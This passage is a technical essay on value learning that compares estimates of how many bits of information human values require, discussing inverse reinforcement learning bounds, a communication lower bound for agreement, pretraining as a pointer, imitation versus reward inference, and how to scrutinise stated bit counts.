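Another way to measure values is by the number of dimensions they have. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that AI can learn human values only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels, leaving perhaps 10 dimensions instead of 1,000. The argument relies on a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for the number m of demonstrations by an expert:

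m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − β))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here k is the number of dimensions, β is the discount, ε is how far the learner may fall short of the expert, and δ is the chance of failure. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 dimensions and 21 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples.

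But the theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, not a number that is necessary. A different proof can lower it, and Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, found one for nearly the same setting. Their bound is

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − β))² × ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is a third of ε if we ignore approximation errors. The number of dimensions now appears only inside the logarithm.

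| Dimensions | Enough according to Abbeel and Ng | Enough according to Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 million | 108 million |
| 1,000 | 21 billion | 191 million |

The gap between 10 and 1,000 dimensions shrinks from a factor of 177 to a factor of 1.8. The newer setup takes about twice as many dimensions to express the same reward functions, but doubling them hardly changes a logarithm. Syed and Schapire believe their analysis also applies to the older algorithm, so most of the gap came from the proof rather than the algorithm.

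Neither formula counts bits. In both, the reward is a weighted sum of k features of the current state, and the learner is given the features. For driving, the features might include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. At ten bits per weight, the weights take 100 bits for 10 features and 10,000 bits for 1,000. The features could take any number of bits. Any reward function R can be written with k = 1 by using R itself as the feature, so k doesn't limit K(R) unless the features are also limited.

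A commenter under the post made this point in reply to someone who had cited evidence that one or a few directions in a model can control whether it behaves well or badly across many topics. The commenter argued that a language model probably has only one or a few internal directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number.

That person agreed that such a direction doesn't describe goodness by itself, and suggested a limit based on the whole model. A model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each, contains a decent approximation of goodness among much else, so the approximation must take less than 8 gigabytes. This is a sound upper limit on the model's own judgments of goodness, once we add the code that runs the model and the question that elicits them. The model's split between preferences and mistakes comes from whatever counts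 as a mistake in the training text. The genome ceiling of 10 gigabytes is close to this figure, but it applies to an organism rather than a model's judgments, so neither figure supports the other.

The post also proposes asking people to make pairwise comparisons and seeing when further answers stop improving predictions of their choices. With 10 dimensions, that should happen after about 150 comparisons. This experiment would be useful, but it would measure the dimensions of people's policies, including their mistakes, so a bias that affected many of the comparisons would show up as another dimension.

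### Bits exchanged to reach agreement

All these figures are upper limits or rough guesses. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a lower limit on a different quantity, the number of bits that agents must exchange to reach agreement. In its model, a group of N agents, some human and some AI, has M objectives, each a function that scores every state. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. For some objectives and starting beliefs, this takes at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, however intelligent the agents are. The paper concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable" and that developers should agree on a small set of objectives.

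In the proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), the bits describe numbers that the agents hold privately. Each agent has a whole number between 1 and 2^n, and the objective is the sum of all the numbers divided by 2^(n+1). With two agents, if one sends t bits about its number, the probability that they agree to within ε is at most 2ε × 2^t. For that probability to reach 1 − δ, t must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)), which is 5.6 bits when ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. A million objectives of this kind take at least 5.6 million bits.

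All of those bits are about private numbers. The agents already have the objectives, and a short program can write out all million of them, because each is the same sum over a different range. The objectives may therefore take only a few hundred bits to describe, while agreement takes millions. Conversely, two agents with the same information and beliefs can agree on the expected score of an objective they already have without exchanging any messages, even if that objective takes a billion bits to describe. The theorem therefore doesn't give a lower bound on K(R). It also doesn't involve separating preferences from mistakes, because it takes the objectives as given.

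The factor of N² looks too high for this example. The proof adds up the bits needed by every pair of agents, but one message can serve many pairs. A hundred agents could each send a rounded number to a coordinator, who would send back the total. That takes about 2,800 bits per objective, whereas counting each pair separately gives about 27,600. The difference matters little for human values because the number of objectives is the more basic obstacle, as Nayebi also says in a summary for a general audience, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*.

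To apply the theorem to human values, we have to decide how many objectives (M) they amount to. We could combine everything the shopper cares about into one reward function, making M equal to 1. The summary discusses the other extreme, where every state of the world needs its own objective and M is astronomically large. Even a small M doesn't guarantee a short description. The summary recommends five objectives for an AI that accepts correction, including truthfulness and having little impact on the world, and each could take many bits to define.

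### Whether pretraining leaves only a pointer

In an online exchange about this result, one participant suggested that a large number of bits would matter less if most of them came from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Values might be large, complex and fragile, but almost entirely deducible from that text given the right pointer to them, so developers would have to supply only the pointer. Another participant replied that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses. Building that space means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the lower limit applies wherever the bits come from. The first participant agreed but said that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

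Both have a point, because they are talking about different quantities. If D is the pretraining text, then

K(R*) ≤ K(D) + K(R*|D) + a constant.

The pointer is K(R*|D), the number of bits needed to specify the values R* given the training data D, whereas the reply concerns the total. The figure of 10^15 bits is for raw text, at about 33 bits a token, and compression would make K(D) several times smaller. Even then, the 5.6 million bits needed for a million objectives would be a tiny fraction of K(D). Nayebi's bound becomes an obstacle only if values consist of vastly more than a million objectives, or if the text contains little information about them.

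Even if K(R*|D) is small, the short pointer that picks out R* from the training data can be hard to find. A 100-bit pointer is one of 2^100 possibilities, about 10^30, which is too many to try even for someone who could recognize the right one. The text also contains both accounts of people like the shopper, and pointers to the two could have about the same length, so choosing between them still takes a normative assumption.

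### Imitating people and maximizing an inferred reward

An AI that only copies what people do doesn't have to separate their preferences from their mistakes, so it needs no such pointer. Abbeel and Ng prove their guarantee by matching the expert's average discounted total for each feature. If the totals match closely, the learner gets about as much reward as the expert under every set of weights, including the negatives of the true ones. They note that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function.

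Suppose an assistant takes over the shopper's next 50 visits to the till and 50 online orders. As before, she would buy chocolate on 80% of the visits and in 10% of the orders, which makes 45 bars. Give the assistant one point each time she gets what she wants:

| Assistant | If she wants chocolate | If she wants to diet |
|---|---|---|
| Copies her | 45 | 55 |
| Maximizes a reward for chocolate | 100 | 0 |
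| Maximizes a reward for no chocolate | 0 | 100 |

The copy does exactly as well as she does on either reading. An assistant that maximizes the right reward does much better, and one that maximizes the wrong reward does as badly as possible.

Syed and Schapire see a drawback in matching the expert, since the learner will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for inferring a reward function instead: the AI has to outperform people, work in new environments, or be interpretable. To outperform a shopper who buys chocolate at the till, the AI has to know whether the purchase is a mistake, so it again has to separate her preferences from her mistakes.

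Syed and Schapire show that a learner who knows whether more of each feature is good or bad can sometimes do better than the expert, whatever the exact weights are. This knowledge takes one bit per feature, so 10 bits for 10 features or 1,000 bits for 1,000 features, and it rules out the reversed reward function. For the shopper, though, the dispute is over whether chocolate is good or bad, and no demonstration supplies that bit.

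An imitator has to learn a person's policy, not her values, so the relevant number of bits is K(π). A claim that values take too many bits to learn is therefore not an objection to imitation.

### Comparing feedback with the bits needed

Some arguments compare the number of bits in a training signal with the number in human values. *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* describes the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow the search to acceptable solutions. A commenter objected that a channel's capacity is only an upper limit on what anyone can do with it. For instance, a very fast connection to someone who speaks another language still leaves a translation problem. The speaker replied that it is harder to get bits that are actually about human values than to get enough bits.

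A record of a million yes-or-no choices can provide up to a million bits about what a shopper does, but none about how to split her policy into preferences and mistakes.

Unlike behavior alone, feedback that labels mistakes provides information about which actions reflect a person's preferences and which are errors. Suppose 300 yes-or-no answers would separate the two. With perfect labelers, 300 labels could be enough. If labelers are wrong at random 20% of the time, each label supplies at most 0.28 bits, so at least about 1,080 labels are needed.

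More labels don't correct an error that the labelers share, and the shopper's own answers can also be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which some participants reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. People also fail to notice some of their own biases.

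A comparison with training data can show that there is too little feedback to determine R*. Training turns a starting model and some feedback into a result, so if R* takes ten million bits to describe given the starting model, a million bits of feedback can't determine it, and training could produce exactly R* only by luck. The relevant count is K(R*|D), where D includes the starting model, and a reward function that is merely close to R* could take far fewer bits. Feedback with more than K(R*|D) bits may still lack the information needed to determine R*.

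### Questions to ask about a stated count

Suppose someone uses the low end of the forum estimate to argue: "Human values take at least 10^8 bytes, or 800 million bits. A million comparisons between AI answers supply at most a million bits. Training on them can therefore cover no more than about 0.1% of human values."

| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| What object does the number describe? | Twenty manuals on animal care, or a similar amount of advice on parenting. Most of the text is about means, so it is not K(R). |
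| Which split does it use, and who decides what a mistake is? | It states none. The manuals' authors decide. |
| What does it take as given? | A language model and a crawl of the internet. If these include the manuals, a list of 20 titles takes about 540 bits. |
| Is it an upper limit, a lower limit or a guess? | A rough guess at what would be enough. "At least" has no support. |
| How accurate must the result be, and how much computation may it take? | About as good as a well-run zoo, with further learning later. The reader may be slightly smarter than people. |
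| Could the programming language change it much? | Not by ordinary standards. A few hundred bits are negligible beside 800 million, though not beside 540. |
| Does the training signal describe the same object? | No. The comparisons show which answers people choose, and they reveal mistakes only if somebody assumes how people err. |

The argument fails at several points. The 0.1% figure is meaningless because it divides bits about choices by bits of veterinary advice. Replacing 800 million with 540 doesn't fix the argument or prove the opposite, since a million comparisons might still not contain the 540 bits that matter.

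A more careful version of the claim would be that naming these 20 manuals takes about 540 bits, plus the length of the instructions for applying them, if the AI has already read the manuals, can understand them, and judges mistakes by their standards. This claim is much narrower, but somebody could check it by writing the instructions and measuring their length.
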